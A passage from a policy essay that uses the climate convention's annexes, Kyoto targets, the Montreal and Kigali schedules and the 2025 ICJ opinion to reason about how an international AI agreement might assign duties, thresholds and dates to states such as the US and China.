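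Negotiators had similar trouble choosing a criterion for the biodiversity convention, according to reports at the time in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks. One proposal defined developed countries as those that gave money to the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects. That would have included India, China and Pakistan and cut them off from support. Limiting the definition to donors that received nothing would have left out Iceland. Mexico rejected a list of all OECD members. Each delegation could work out how a criterion would affect its own country before agreeing to it, which is a good reason to settle a formula before anyone knows exactly which countries it will cover.

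### Turkey, Kazakhstan and Belarus

Turkey spent years trying to leave the groups with heavier obligations. It objected to being in both Annex I, the list of industrialised states, and Annex II, whose members must provide climate funding. It refused to join the convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to remove it from Annex II and recognise its "special circumstances". It joined in 2004 with no duty to pay, but it was still in Annex I and so lacked a developing country's access to climate funds. *Frozen in Time while Icebergs are Melting* (Gökpınar and Aktaş, 2023) explains Turkey's policy by four interests: domestic coal, industrial growth, trade with the European Union and access to those funds. Turkey joined the Kyoto Protocol in 2009 with no emission target, so being in Annex I imposed little on it, but it continued to dispute its listing.

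Kazakhstan wanted to move the other way, into Annex I. In 1998 it and Argentina offered to take on emission targets, which meant joining that group. Castro and colleagues report that other developing countries fiercely opposed them, fearing a precedent that would lead to targets for everyone. In 2000 Kazakhstan used a clause that lets a state volunteer for Annex I duties by notifying the United Nations. Once it ratified Kyoto in 2009, it counted as an Annex I state under the protocol but remained a non-Annex I state under the convention. It had no target in Annex B until 2012, when the Doha Amendment gave it one as part of Kyoto's second round of targets.

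Argentina had more to lose by moving. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, explain that it could not adopt a voluntary target as a non-Annex I state, and that joining Annex I might have affected its development aid. They analysed agreements and disagreements between pairs of countries in the negotiations from 1995 to 2013 and found that states were more likely to support members of their own group, even after allowing for differences in wealth and other characteristics. The effect was stronger among the non-Annex I states, although they had less in common.

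They argue that these states shared an exemption worth defending, so one member's departure threatened the rest. They found no support for the alternative explanation, that states had gradually come to identify with their group. Records of who agreed with whom can't prove motives, but the result fits what happened to Kazakhstan and Argentina. It also suggests that putting a weaker limit in an AI agreement would create a bloc with a reason to keep that limit.

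Belarus had the simplest case but the worst result. It was already in Annex I but had no Kyoto target, because it hadn't yet joined the convention when the others negotiated theirs. In November 2006 the parties adopted UNFCCC's *Amendment to Annex B to the Kyoto Protocol* (2006), which would have added Belarus to Annex B at 92% of its base-year emissions. To take effect, the amendment needed formal acceptance from three-fourths of the protocol's parties, or 144 states. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* lists 30 acceptances, the last in 2017, five years after the end of the period for which Belarus wanted the target.

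Other states had reason to hesitate, because Belarus's emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy and a target of 92% would have given it a large surplus of emission permits to sell without making new cuts. In *The road less travelled*, Depledge (2009) studies all three countries and blames a combination of onerous procedures, contentious politics and similar worries about the environmental effect. She still argues for looser rules on amending Annex B, because new participants would help bridge the divide between the groups. *Simplifying the Procedures Governing the Accession of a Party to Annex B* (2008) also concludes that the procedures took so long that in practice they kept states from joining.

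Those two studies are right about the procedure, but easier entry would have made the surplus problem worse. An AI agreement could have a similar problem if a state with no developer subject to the full duties volunteered for them to get access to chips or a seat on the council. Drafters should make moving up easy and tie any benefits to actual inspections or costs.

### How long changes took

UNFCCC's *Proposal from Belarus for amendments to the Kyoto Protocol* (2009) set out a faster way to change states' targets. If a state volunteered for a new or stricter target and the parties adopted it, the change would bind everyone six months after official notice, with no ratification needed. The convention already had a similar rule for its own annexes, under which a change takes effect after six months except for states that object. The table compares the two procedures, using METR's figure of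 3.6 months for each doubling of AI time horizons.

| Change | Parties agreed | Took effect | Months | Doublings at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six states join Annex I | December 1997 | August 1998 | 8 | 2 |
| Turkey leaves Annex II | November 2001 | June 2002 | 8 | 2 |
| Malta joins Annex I | December 2009 | October 2010 | 10 | 3 |
| Cyprus joins Annex I | December 2011 | January 2013 | 13 | 4 |
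| Doha Amendment to Kyoto | December 2012 | December 2020 | 97 | 27 |
| Belarus joins Annex B | November 2006 | Never | – | – |

The Doha Amendment's targets covered 2013 to 2020. Nigeria became the 144th state to accept it, hours before the deadline, and it took effect on 31 December 2020, a day before it was due to expire (Climate Home News, *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash*). Some governments, including those of the European Union, had been working towards their targets anyway, so the delay did less harm than it might have. An AI agreement that required inspections couldn't rely on such early compliance, because inspectors need a legal right to enter.

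Twenty-seven doublings would multiply a one-hour time horizon by about 134 million, to more than 15,000 years. This calculation shows that any threshold in the text would have lost its meaning long before the amendment took effect, though it is not a forecast. Even the quicker procedure took long enough for between two and four doublings, which would make time horizons four to twelve times longer. That procedure could start only after the parties had met and agreed, and the state joining Annex I had approved.

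A treaty body can act faster, as the aviation agency ICAO did in 2020. The pandemic had grounded flights, which would have lowered CORSIA's original baseline and increased what airlines owed. In June, ICAO's council switched the baseline to 2019 emissions without asking states to ratify the change. Relaxing a burden is easier to agree on than imposing one, but the legal route would be the same for stricter rules.

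### Six states under each rule

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies with the strongest public models, are American. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Britain's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Mistral in France trains large models, but not at the frontier. The UAE has trained its own Falcon models and is building very large data centres with American partners. Indian developers such as Sarvam train much smaller models.

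The table applies each way of sorting to these states. "Full" means the heavier duties and "lighter" means an exemption, a delay or reduced costs. The entries are judgements based on the facts above, because no treaty defines any of these tests for AI.

| Rule | US | China | UK | France | UAE | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 list (Annex I) | Full | Lighter | Full | Full | Lighter | Lighter |
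| Developing status and few AI chips per person | Full | Lighter | Full | Full | Full | Lighter |
| States that together do 90% of frontier training | Full | Full | Lighter, unless DeepMind counts as British | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter |
| Past contribution to frontier AI (Brazil's method) | Largest share | Large share | Small share, larger with DeepMind | Small share | Very small share | Very small share |
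| High income per head | Full | Lighter, but close to the line | Full | Full | Full | Lighter |
| Own developers reach a milestone set at today's frontier | Full | Full within months | Lighter, unless DeepMind counts as British | Lighter until reached | Lighter until reached | Lighter until reached |

Three of the rules put China in the group with lighter obligations, so they would not work for limits on automated research. Copying Annex I would bind France and exempt China. The income test would do the same and would also bind the UAE. Using income may be reasonable for setting fees, but it is a poor guide to what a country's developers can build. CORSIA's other test, a 0.5% share, might also bring in France or the UAE, depending on whether the drafters counted completed training runs or installed chips.

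The two rules based on frontier training come closest to sorting states by the risk they create. Under both, it is unclear which state is responsible for a laboratory like DeepMind, because Britain hosts much of the staff, an American company owns it, and a training run may take place in a third country. If only ownership counted, British inspectors would have no duty to visit researchers in London. If only location counted, a company could choose its inspectors by choosing where to operate. It would be safer to give the duty to inspect to every state that controls the company, the staff or the computers, and let those states agree on who does the inspection.

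### What an automatic rule needs

An automatic graduation rule moves a state into a group with heavier duties when a measurement crosses a threshold, without a vote on that state. Governments would have to consent to this when they ratify the agreement. Under the climate convention, a state joined Annex I only with its own approval, and few states with lighter duties ever agreed to join. A government is more likely to accept a future duty if it doesn't expect to reach the threshold for some time.

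Someone other than the state concerned has to do the measuring. An international team could run agreed tests on each developer's best models, including unreleased ones. If a government refuses to provide a model or the records needed to assess it, the rule should presume that the state has crossed the threshold until it shows otherwise. If missing data instead left the state in the group with lighter obligations, refusing would be the easiest way to stay there.

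Notice periods also have to be short. Belarus's six months would have been a great improvement for Kyoto, but time horizons can triple in that time. If a state needs six months to train inspectors and pass laws, it has to begin preparing at an earlier warning line, set at about a third of the trigger. The full duty could then start within weeks of the state crossing the trigger.

The tests will become outdated, and a treaty that named one set of tasks could be left with a test that every model passes. A technical body should be able to replace the tasks without a new round of ratification, as ICAO's council could change its baseline. But changing the level of danger at which the duty begins is a political decision, which governments will probably want to make themselves.

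Some early signs can show that a rule is bad. Developers may report many training runs just under the limit, or split one large project among several companies. Governments may argue more about their category than about its duties, as Turkey did. If a state in the lighter group releases a model as capable as those from states with full duties, the rule has already failed for that state, whatever the official measurements show.

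Drafters can also track how much of the regulated activity takes place in states with full duties. The climate convention did not require the parties to revise the Annex I list when the listed states' share of emissions fell below half. An AI agreement could require the parties to publish the equivalent share of frontier training every few months and to revise their list if it fell below, say, 90%.

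## How rivals fought over who counts as developed

The climate convention had no rule for updating Annex I, so governments could change who had duties only by negotiating, and they argued about it for more than thirty years. The United States and other industrialised states wanted the large developing economies, above all China, to accept duties closer to their own. China, India and most other developing countries wanted to keep the 1992 division. In the later rounds, the main dispute was between the United States and China.

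### Berlin and the US Senate

The convention's parties held their first conference in Berlin in 1995. According to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996), they agreed that the industrialised states' existing commitments were inadequate. They also agreed to consider a proposal from small island states that industrialised countries cut their emissions by 20% by 2005.

Developing countries refused binding commitments. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* summarises their argument that the Annex I states bore historical responsibility, while developing countries had to put growth and ending poverty first and were less able to pay. The other parties accepted this in the Berlin Mandate, the instructions for negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol. It was a good argument in 1995. The convention's preamble, which every party had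 accepted, said that developing countries' emissions per person were relatively low and that their share of the world total would grow.

American senators were more worried about that expected growth. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any agreement that limited Annex I emissions "unless the protocol or other agreement also mandates new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same compliance period. The draft introduced in June had named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea among the 129 countries without such commitments.

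The Byrd-Hagel resolution demanded that developing countries limit their emissions in the same years as developed countries, but not that their targets be equal. A developing country could have satisfied it with a much weaker commitment, such as a limit on how fast its emissions grew, but not with a promise to start later. The Berlin Mandate ruled out any new commitment for developing countries, so no treaty could satisfy both. Negotiators at Kyoto kept to the mandate, and the United States never ratified the result.

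The Byrd-Hagel resolution was not binding (Congressional Record, 1997), but it mattered because a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Susan Biniaz, for many years the State Department's lead climate lawyer, points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that it applied to more than Kyoto. Its words "or thereafter" meant that her colleagues had to keep the same objection in mind for every later agreement.

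### Bali, Copenhagen and Durban

In Bali in December 2007, the parties began negotiating what would follow Kyoto's first targets. Their plan referred to "developed" and "developing" countries instead of the annexes, without defining either term. Developing countries agreed for the first time to negotiate over actions they would take to limit their emissions with support from richer states.

The last dispute in Bali was over where to put the words "measurable, reportable and verifiable". Industrialised states wanted them to apply to developing countries' actions. India and its allies insisted that they also apply to the money and technology those countries would receive. The United States rejected the change at first, then gave way after other delegations criticised it in the open session.

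By then China emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country, but Castro and colleagues note that negotiators still could not seriously discuss binding commitments for it. China replied that its emissions per person remained far below the American level and that much of its industry produced goods for export. Both points were true, but neither reduced the effect of its total emissions on the climate.

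The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 brought the two governments closer but did not end the division. President Barack Obama settled the main terms of an accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Annex I states would submit emission targets for 2020, and other states would submit "actions" in a separate appendix. China offered to lower its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% from 2005 levels, which allowed its total emissions to keep rising.

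Verification was again one of the hardest points. The United States wanted outsiders to check China's actions, but China refused outside checks on actions it funded itself. They settled on "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. Several other governments objected to a text they had not helped write, and the conference only took note of it.

At Durban in 2011, the parties agreed to negotiate a new agreement "applicable to all". Industrialised states wanted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to reflect current economic conditions, and developing countries refused. Rajamani explains that the Durban decision therefore omitted the principle, but placed the new agreement "under the Convention", which brought the principle back by implication. At the next two conferences, the parties referred only to the convention's "principles"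 in general. Each side could defend the Durban wording at home, because a treaty can apply to all states without requiring the same of each.

### Whether the annexes made the conflict worse

Rich and poor countries would have disagreed about climate policy even without the annexes. To find out whether the annexes added to the disagreement, researchers have to compare countries that were otherwise alike but belonged to different groups. Castro and colleagues published the first such test in 2014. The figures here come from their January 2012 working paper, which reached the same conclusion.

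The researchers used daily reports from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin covering about 90 days of talks between Bali and Copenhagen. For each of nine active participants, they counted how often each of 173 countries and coalitions spoke in its support. The nine included the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India and an alliance of small island states. They then estimated the effect of being in Annex I, controlling for factors such as income, emissions, population, language and vulnerability to climate change.

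Annex I membership had a statistically significant effect for seven of the nine, always in the expected direction. Members supported about four percentage points more of Russia's statements than similar non-members did, and 0.65 points more of the European Union's. They supported about half a point less of China's and India's. Half a point is a sizable difference because countries rarely spoke in support of anyone. On average, each supported only 0.95% of China's statements and 0.70% of India's.

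The researchers also matched each Annex I member with the five most similar countries outside the annex, and vice versa. This raised the estimated effect to 5.4 points for Russia and 2.9 points for India. However, only seven or eight Annex I members had suitable matches, partly because the study counted the European Union as one participant. The results for the United States, China and the European Union were not statistically significant. The matching also left out how often each country spoke, even though this predicted support in all nine original regressions. The annexes probably deepened the divide, but the study doesn't establish precisely by how much.

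Castro and colleagues suggest that the order of the talks could matter, as well as group identity and a shared privilege. If each group agrees on a position before meeting the other, the two positions may end up further apart than if everyone had talked together. Party primaries can similarly produce candidates far from the average voter. The 2014 study could not separate the effects of identity, privilege and the order of talks.

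Castro and Kammerer tried to do so in 2021 with a much larger set of exchanges. Four people coded 62,097 exchanges that took place from 1995 to 2013, 51,928 of them cooperative and 10,169 conflictual. In November 1999, for example, the European Union suggested increasing participation in emission limits after Kyoto's first period, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility. The coders recorded that China and India each opposed the European Union and agreed with each other. When two coders worked on the same text, they nearly always agreed.

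Belonging to the same group raised the predicted probability that two countries would cooperate by 7% to 27%, depending on the group and the topic, even after the researchers allowed for the countries' past dealings with each other. The table shows this result as a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of cooperative exchanges for each conflictual one. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high for two countries in the same group as for two from different groups. The values follow from the coefficients in the researchers' fullest model.

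| Countries in the exchange | Talks on emission commitments | Talks on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Both non-Annex I | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| Both Annex I | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The non-Annex I countries cooperated with each other most on emission commitments, from which they were exempt. Their odds of cooperating were about three times as high on this topic as on others. Annex I countries did not cooperate more with each other on this topic. Their value in the table is higher there only because exchanges between the two groups became more hostile. The European Union wanted binding targets, while the United States wanted either to drop them or to extend them to the large developing economies.

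Cooperation within each group didn't increase over the years, though it should have if a growing group identity had caused the polarisation. Activity peaked when there was more to negotiate, as in 2005 and 2009–2010, and then fell back. Castro and Kammerer therefore attribute the polarisation mainly to material incentives, at least among the states with the exemption.

This evidence calls for caution because the data begin after the annexes were created, so they can't show how the same countries behaved before. The non-Annex I group also overlaps heavily with the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that dates from 1964. Controlling for membership in that coalition weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. Some of the loyalty probably existed before the exemption, which then gave members something specific to defend.

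### After Paris, an argument about money

The United States and China made the first large break with the old division in November 2014, when Obama and President Xi Jinping announced their next climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Both countries now had targets, though the targets were far from equal. Their joint statement also added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of differentiated responsibilities.

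As Rajamani recounts, a conference in Lima adopted nearly the same words a few weeks later, and they went into the Paris Agreement. China and India could argue that the words changed nothing, because "respective capabilities" already change over time, while the United States could argue that the new wording made the categories themselves changeable.

Castro and Kammerer expected that dropping the annexes would help end the stalemate. It did for emissions, because no group had an exemption left to defend. But the agreement still required only "developed" countries to provide climate finance and merely encouraged others to contribute. Much of the dispute therefore moved from emissions to finance, along with the material incentive behind it.

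American politicians also continued to attack the label. In March 2023 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for the PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act, a unanimous vote like the one on Byrd-Hagel. The bill would have made it US policy to oppose treating China as a developing country in treaties and international organisations. Its supporters argued that the world's second-largest economy was getting loans and lighter obligations meant for poor countries. Chinese officials answered that the United States had no right to decide China's status. China's income per person was less than a fifth of the American figure. The bill never became law.

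The argument over money reached a critical point in Baku in November 2024, when the parties had to replace an earlier goal of $100 billion a year. The European Union, the United States and others wanted China and the rich Gulf states to share the duty to pay. Switzerland proposed criteria based on income and emissions that would have included some of them. Developing countries replied that the existing donors had reached the $100 billion two years late and now wanted others to cover their share. Both complaints were fair, because the list of donors was out of date and adding donors could have let the existing ones pay less.

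The parties settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead" and developing ones encouraged to contribute voluntarily. China had told the conference that it had provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan, about $24 billion, for other developing countries since 2016. It could present itself as a contributor without accepting a duty to contribute. The donors wanted the money, so this was a real concession to them, but they could not hold China to any amount.

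### The Court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice held that, under the wording added in the Paris Agreement, a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. The Court described a spectrum of states rather than two permanent groups. The most developed states, which have large past emissions and the means to cut current ones, are at one end, and the least developed are at the other. States that have "progressed considerably" since 1992 are in between, some of which now emit a great deal and have the capacity to act.

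This is closer to the American reading than to the Chinese one. Foster concludes in *Principles of International Environmental Law, including CBDR* that a state's obligations can increase as its circumstances change. She gives China as the most obvious example, although the Court did not name it. China's government still welcomed the opinion. A foreign ministry spokesman said it reflected the long-held positions of most developing countries, including China (AFP, *China hails 'positive' ICJ ruling on climate reparations*, 2025).

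Judge Xue Hanqin, who is Chinese, was more critical in her separate opinion, which Lovleen Bhullar quotes in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Climate Protection and the “Global North-South Divide”* (2025). Xue counted 40 states at the developed end of the spectrum, 44 at the least developed end and 110 in the middle. She argued that the middle category had no "specific and credible criteria" and no legal basis in the treaties, and that it could disturb the existing division of burdens. Most states in it still have low emissions per person. Bhullar adds that the Court mentioned the least developed states' low past emissions, but did not do the same for the middle group.

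Rajamani agrees with Xue that the middle group lacks criteria, but replies that the treaties' other categories lack them too, because states largely placed themselves on the 1992 list. Xue's objection therefore applies as much to the old division as to the Court's, but it is still a serious problem for anyone applying the opinion. Cambridge International Law Journal's *Dynamic differentiation and common but differentiated responsibilities under the Paris Agreement* raises three ways a state's category might change: the parties could amend the annexes, the state could relabel itself, as South Africa suggested, or the change could happen automatically. The Court required an assessment of each state's circumstances but did not say who should make it.

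Other critics think the Court gave the past too little weight. It tied the care a state must take to prevent climate harm, known as due diligence, mainly to the state's current means. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* argues that the Court acknowledged historical responsibility without explaining what difference it should make in practice. As a result, poorer states may find it harder to claim climate finance as something they are owed, and may have to ask for it as aid.

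Rajamani also finds the omission significant, but she shows why the Court would have found the gap hard to fill. If past harm raised the standard of care, the Court would have had to decide whether this applied only to the climate or to every kind of environmental damage, including pollution between two neighbouring countries. Countries' shares of past emissions also change over time. The Court cited a finding that 42% of all human greenhouse gas emissions up to 2019 had occurred since 1990, a period when China and other developing economies were growing fast.

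The criticism is strongest on finance. Present capability is a good guide to who can cut emissions, but it doesn't explain why one rich state should pay more than another that caused less damage. Governments use whichever argument suits them. According to The Global Observatory, a bloc of wealthier developing countries cites historical responsibility to press industrialised states for cuts and money, while industrialised states cite present capability to press large developing emitters. Small island states need both arguments, because they want money from those who caused the problem and rapid cuts from everyone who can make them.

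### Keeping a label without its benefits

Two months after the opinion, China gave up one advantage of developing-country status but kept the status. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, and those that say they are can claim longer deadlines and weaker obligations. The United States had objected to this for years. On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese trade officials stressed that China was still a developing country and would keep the special treatment it already had.

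Brazil and South Korea had made similar promises in 2019. The method works because a government can accept heavier duties without telling its own public, or its partners in the Group of 77, that it has changed sides. Its weakness is that the state decides how much to give up. China's promise covered only new negotiations, and no other member could extend it.

### Who would want to be called a leader in AI

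Being a large emitter brings a government little prestige, so most states in climate talks had reason to prefer the category with lighter obligations. But governments like to be seen as leading in AI. In January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States was the leader in AI and intended to keep it that way. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said around the same time that Britain would be one of the great AI superpowers.

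Chinese officials have been more careful to leave both positions open. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 but admitted a gap with developed countries. Xi told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that China had to recognise the gaps and work harder to close them. Abroad, China speaks on AI as a member of the developing world. In July 2024 it sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Its own plan for such help, published that September, offers "South-South cooperation", the UN's term for cooperation among developing countries.

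China could therefore ask for a following state's duties without contradicting much of what it has said. The United States could hardly make the same request, but it could argue that China no longer trails by enough to justify different duties. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said China was only three to six months behind. He was warning at the time that strict controls on American chip exports could hand foreign markets to Chinese companies. An official defending those controls would have had reason to describe a wider gap.

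These statements are poor evidence of rank, because officials choose them to suit the policy they are defending. They would be even less reliable if leading countries took on duties because of their rank. A government might keep telling investors that its companies were ahead while telling inspectors that they were behind. Companies would sometimes expose the contradiction, because they have to publish impressive results to win customers, but a developer that kept its best system for internal use would not. Self-declared categories like the WTO's would therefore be a poor substitute for independent tests.

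Even with good tests, the two governments would disagree about whether their limits should be equal. China could argue that American chip controls are one reason its developers are behind, and that an equal limit would make the gap permanent. This is a better argument than its climate one about past emissions, because the United States is still imposing the disadvantage. The United States could reply that a Chinese system would be as dangerous as an American one, and that a lighter limit would let China overtake it. The American argument is stronger on the limit itself, but the Chinese argument is a reason to negotiate over chips at the same time.

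The Senate would probably apply something like the Byrd-Hagel test to the result. In 1997, senators asked for commitments in the same compliance period. Kyoto's first period lasted five years, so a Chinese duty that began six months after the American one would have fallen within that period. But at the pace METR reports, senators could reasonably see even a six-month delay as a chance for China to take the lead. An agreement that bound both countries on the same day would be much easier to defend in Washington.

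China's WTO decision suggests how Beijing might accept this. The agreement could set the same limit for any state with a frontier developer and avoid the words "developed" and "developing". China could then go on calling itself a developing country, and American politicians would not have to approve a text that called it one. The labels would return, though, if the agreement promised money or technology to "developing countries". Baku shows how much governments will argue over a term when a duty to pay depends on it. Drafters could avoid that dispute by basing support on something measurable, such as whether a state has the staff to inspect its own data centres.

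Other states would have less reason to take China's side than they did in climate talks. Developing countries defended each other's exemptions partly because they expected to lose their own next. If a limit applies only to states with frontier developers, a country such as Kenya or Peru loses nothing and is safer when China accepts it. Those countries may still support China if they depend on it for AI models, training and data centres.

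## Setting different thresholds, dates and duties

Even if Washington and Beijing accepted one rule for every state with a frontier developer, they would still have to agree on its numbers. Climate negotiators have bargained for decades over targets that differ by state, and those targets have often not reflected how much effort each state had to make. The numbers matter more in an AI agreement, where a modest difference in a threshold can change which state is ahead.

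### Kyoto's targets

Annex B gives each listed state a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The state's "assigned amount", the most it could emit in total over the five years from 2008 to 2012, is that percentage of its base-year emissions multiplied by five. Australia's target was 108%, and the UNFCCC puts its base-year emissions at about 548 million tonnes, so it could emit about 2.96 billion tonnes over the five years.

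The targets in the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* range from an 8% cut for the European Union and several of its neighbours to a 10% increase for Iceland. The target was a 7% cut for the United States and a 6% cut for Canada and Japan. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand only had to stay at their base-year level, and Norway could emit 1% more.

No formula produced these numbers, and they can't be used to rank states by effort. Australia got an emissions increase and a clause that let it count forest clearing in its 1990 emissions. Clearing had already slowed by 1997, so the clause gave it a high baseline. Japan already used energy efficiently, so its 6% cut was harder to achieve than it looks.

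Equal percentages wouldn't have settled the matter either. Stone gives the example of a 1985 agreement that required every party to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30%, which could mean very different tonnages and costs for different parties. He also notes that Greece and Portugal had Kyoto targets although they were comparatively poor.

Those two got easier targets because other EU members took on larger cuts. All 15 members of the European Union had a target of −8% in Annex B, but the protocol allowed a group of states to meet their targets jointly. The members agreed in June 1998 on how to divide the cut, and they notified the United Nations when they ratified the protocol in May 2002. UNFCCC (2002) lists the terms. According to the European Commission, the shares ran from a 28% cut for Luxembourg to a 27% increase for Portugal. Germany and Denmark each took a 21% cut and Britain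 took 12.5%. France only had to keep its emissions level, while Spain could increase its emissions by 15% and Greece by 25%.

The Commission says that the shares reflected each member's relative wealth. The legal text in the Official Journal of the European Communities (2002) lists the criteria as expected economic growth, energy mix and industrial structure. Because Germany was so large, its 21% cut came to nearly 260 million tonnes a year, far more than the combined increases of about 97 million tonnes for Portugal, Spain, Greece, Ireland and Sweden. Germany could accept a cut this deep because its emissions had dropped steeply after 1990, when much of East German industry closed.

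The base year caused disagreement even within this friendly group. Denmark had imported an unusual amount of electricity in 1990, which made its own emissions look low and its target harder to reach. It let ratification go ahead only after the others agreed to reopen the subject. CORDIS reported that they postponed the discussion until 2006, when they would convert the percentages into tonnes. The 15 members eventually cut their domestic emissions by 11.7%, well beyond the joint target.

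A group of states couldn't share a limit on AI capability in this way, because one state's caution doesn't make up for another's dangerous project. The group could still divide a total amount of computing among its members.

### Russia's and Ukraine's surplus

Russia and Ukraine agreed at Kyoto to keep their emissions at or below 1990 levels, but their emissions had already fallen far below those levels as Soviet industry collapsed. In 2008–2012 Russia emitted roughly a third less than in 1990, and Ukraine emitted less than half of its 1990 level. Neither needed a climate policy to meet its target. Together they finished the period with unused allowances for about eight billion tonnes of emissions, more than two-thirds of them Russian.

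Unused allowances were a problem under Kyoto because states could sell them, which let the buyer emit more without anyone else emitting less. States could also keep unused allowances for the next period. The European Commission says the surplus threatened to undermine incentives to meet the new targets. The parties therefore limited how much a state could carry over, and the likely buyers, including the European Union, Japan and Australia, declared that they would not buy the old allowances. The Doha Amendment also cancelled any part of a state's new allowance that exceeded its average emissions in 2008–2010, which in effect replaced the 1990 baseline with a recent one.

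Russia's generous target was useful because a costly one would have made Russia less willing to ratify Kyoto. Once the United States had pulled out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia.

An AI agreement could create a similar surplus if it gave each state a quota of computing for training. A state whose developers needed only a tenth of its quota could rent the rest to a foreign company that had used up its own. The simplest protection is to make quotas non-transferable and let any unused part lapse each year. A capability threshold is safer in this respect because a state that stays below it has no surplus to sell.

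### Later dates in the ozone agreements

The Montreal Protocol let developing states give up chlorofluorocarbons 14 years after industrialised ones, but it didn't leave them free until then. They had to freeze their use in 1999 at the average for 1995–1997, before the interim cuts began. (Stone dates the first of those cuts, the halving, to 2002, but the protocol's schedule has 2005.)

In 2016 the parties agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons. Hydrofluorocarbons replaced the older chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners and don't damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment has four timetables.

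| States | First limit | Intermediate step | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised states | 10% cut in 2019 | 70% cut in 2029 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 5% cut in 2020 | 70% cut in 2029 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing states, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 30% cut in 2035 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies | Freeze in 2028 | 20% cut in 2037 | 85% cut in 2047 |

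The final duties are almost the same, but the last group reaches its final step 11 years after the first. Hot countries with fast-growing demand for air conditioning argued for the extra time. Waiting also makes compliance cheaper, because industrialised states have to develop and pay for substitutes first.

The baselines are a weaker part of the design. Most developing states measure their cuts against their use in 2020–2022, and India's group against 2024–2026. Governments adopted the amendment before those years, so a state could earn a larger allowance by using more of the chemicals before its limit began. An AI duty that measured each developer against its own recent record would create the same incentive, and a developer could act on it within months.

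Delays of 11 or 14 years were tolerable because the damage depends on the total amount released, and the states with later dates started from a low level. Making refrigerators for longer also didn't give a state power over the states that had stopped.

### A higher threshold for the state behind

To see what a concession does in AI, count months from the day the leading state's models reach a threshold of *T* hours. Suppose that time horizons double every *d* months in both states and that the following state is *L* months behind. After *t* months, the following state's time horizon is

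*T* × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*).

If the drafters multiply its threshold by *k*, its duty begins when this expression equals *kT*. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = *L* + *d* × log₂(*k*),

where log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings needed to multiply something by *k*. It is 1 for a doubled threshold and 2 for a quadrupled one.

The table sets *d* at 3.6 months, the figure from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and *L* at an illustrative seven months. It assumes that the leading state's threshold is 100 hours and that the duty is to stop making more capable models.

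| Following state's threshold | Month in which it must stop | Final time horizon of the leading state | Final time horizon of the following state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 hours | 0 | 100 hours | 26 hours |
| 50 hours | 3.4 | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| 100 hours | 7 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 200 hours | 10.6 | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| 400 hours | 14.2 | 100 hours | 400 hours |

If the trailing state's threshold is four times the leader's, it catches up with the halted leader in month 7, continues for another 7.2 months and ends with four times the leader's time horizon. No leading state that understood this would agree to it. The higher threshold also defeats the purpose of stopping, because the trailing state still builds a system far beyond the level that the parties judged dangerous.

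Even a common threshold changes the race, because the leader has to wait seven months while its rival catches up, and so loses its whole lead. Stopping both states on the same day would instead lock in the leader's advantage of almost four to one. Neither rule is neutral, and American negotiators would probably call a common date fair, while Chinese negotiators would probably say the same of a common threshold.

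A threshold in between would be a compromise. At 60 hours in the table, the following state would stop in the fifth month. The Washington naval treaty made a similar compromise when it held Japan to 60% of American tonnage after Japan had asked for 70%. A fixed ratio is a lasting sign of the weaker party's rank, and many Japanese officers resented this one from the start. It lasted for about 14 years, with Japan giving notice in 1934 that it would leave.

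Extra time has the same effect as a higher threshold. If the following state has the same threshold but a grace period of *g* months, it can reach 2^(*g*/*d*) times the threshold before it has to stop. A grace period of 7.2 months is equivalent to quadrupling the threshold, and a year is equivalent to multiplying it by ten. The ten-year delay in the Montreal Protocol would allow 33 doublings, or roughly ten-billion-fold growth, so for AI it would amount to a permanent exemption.

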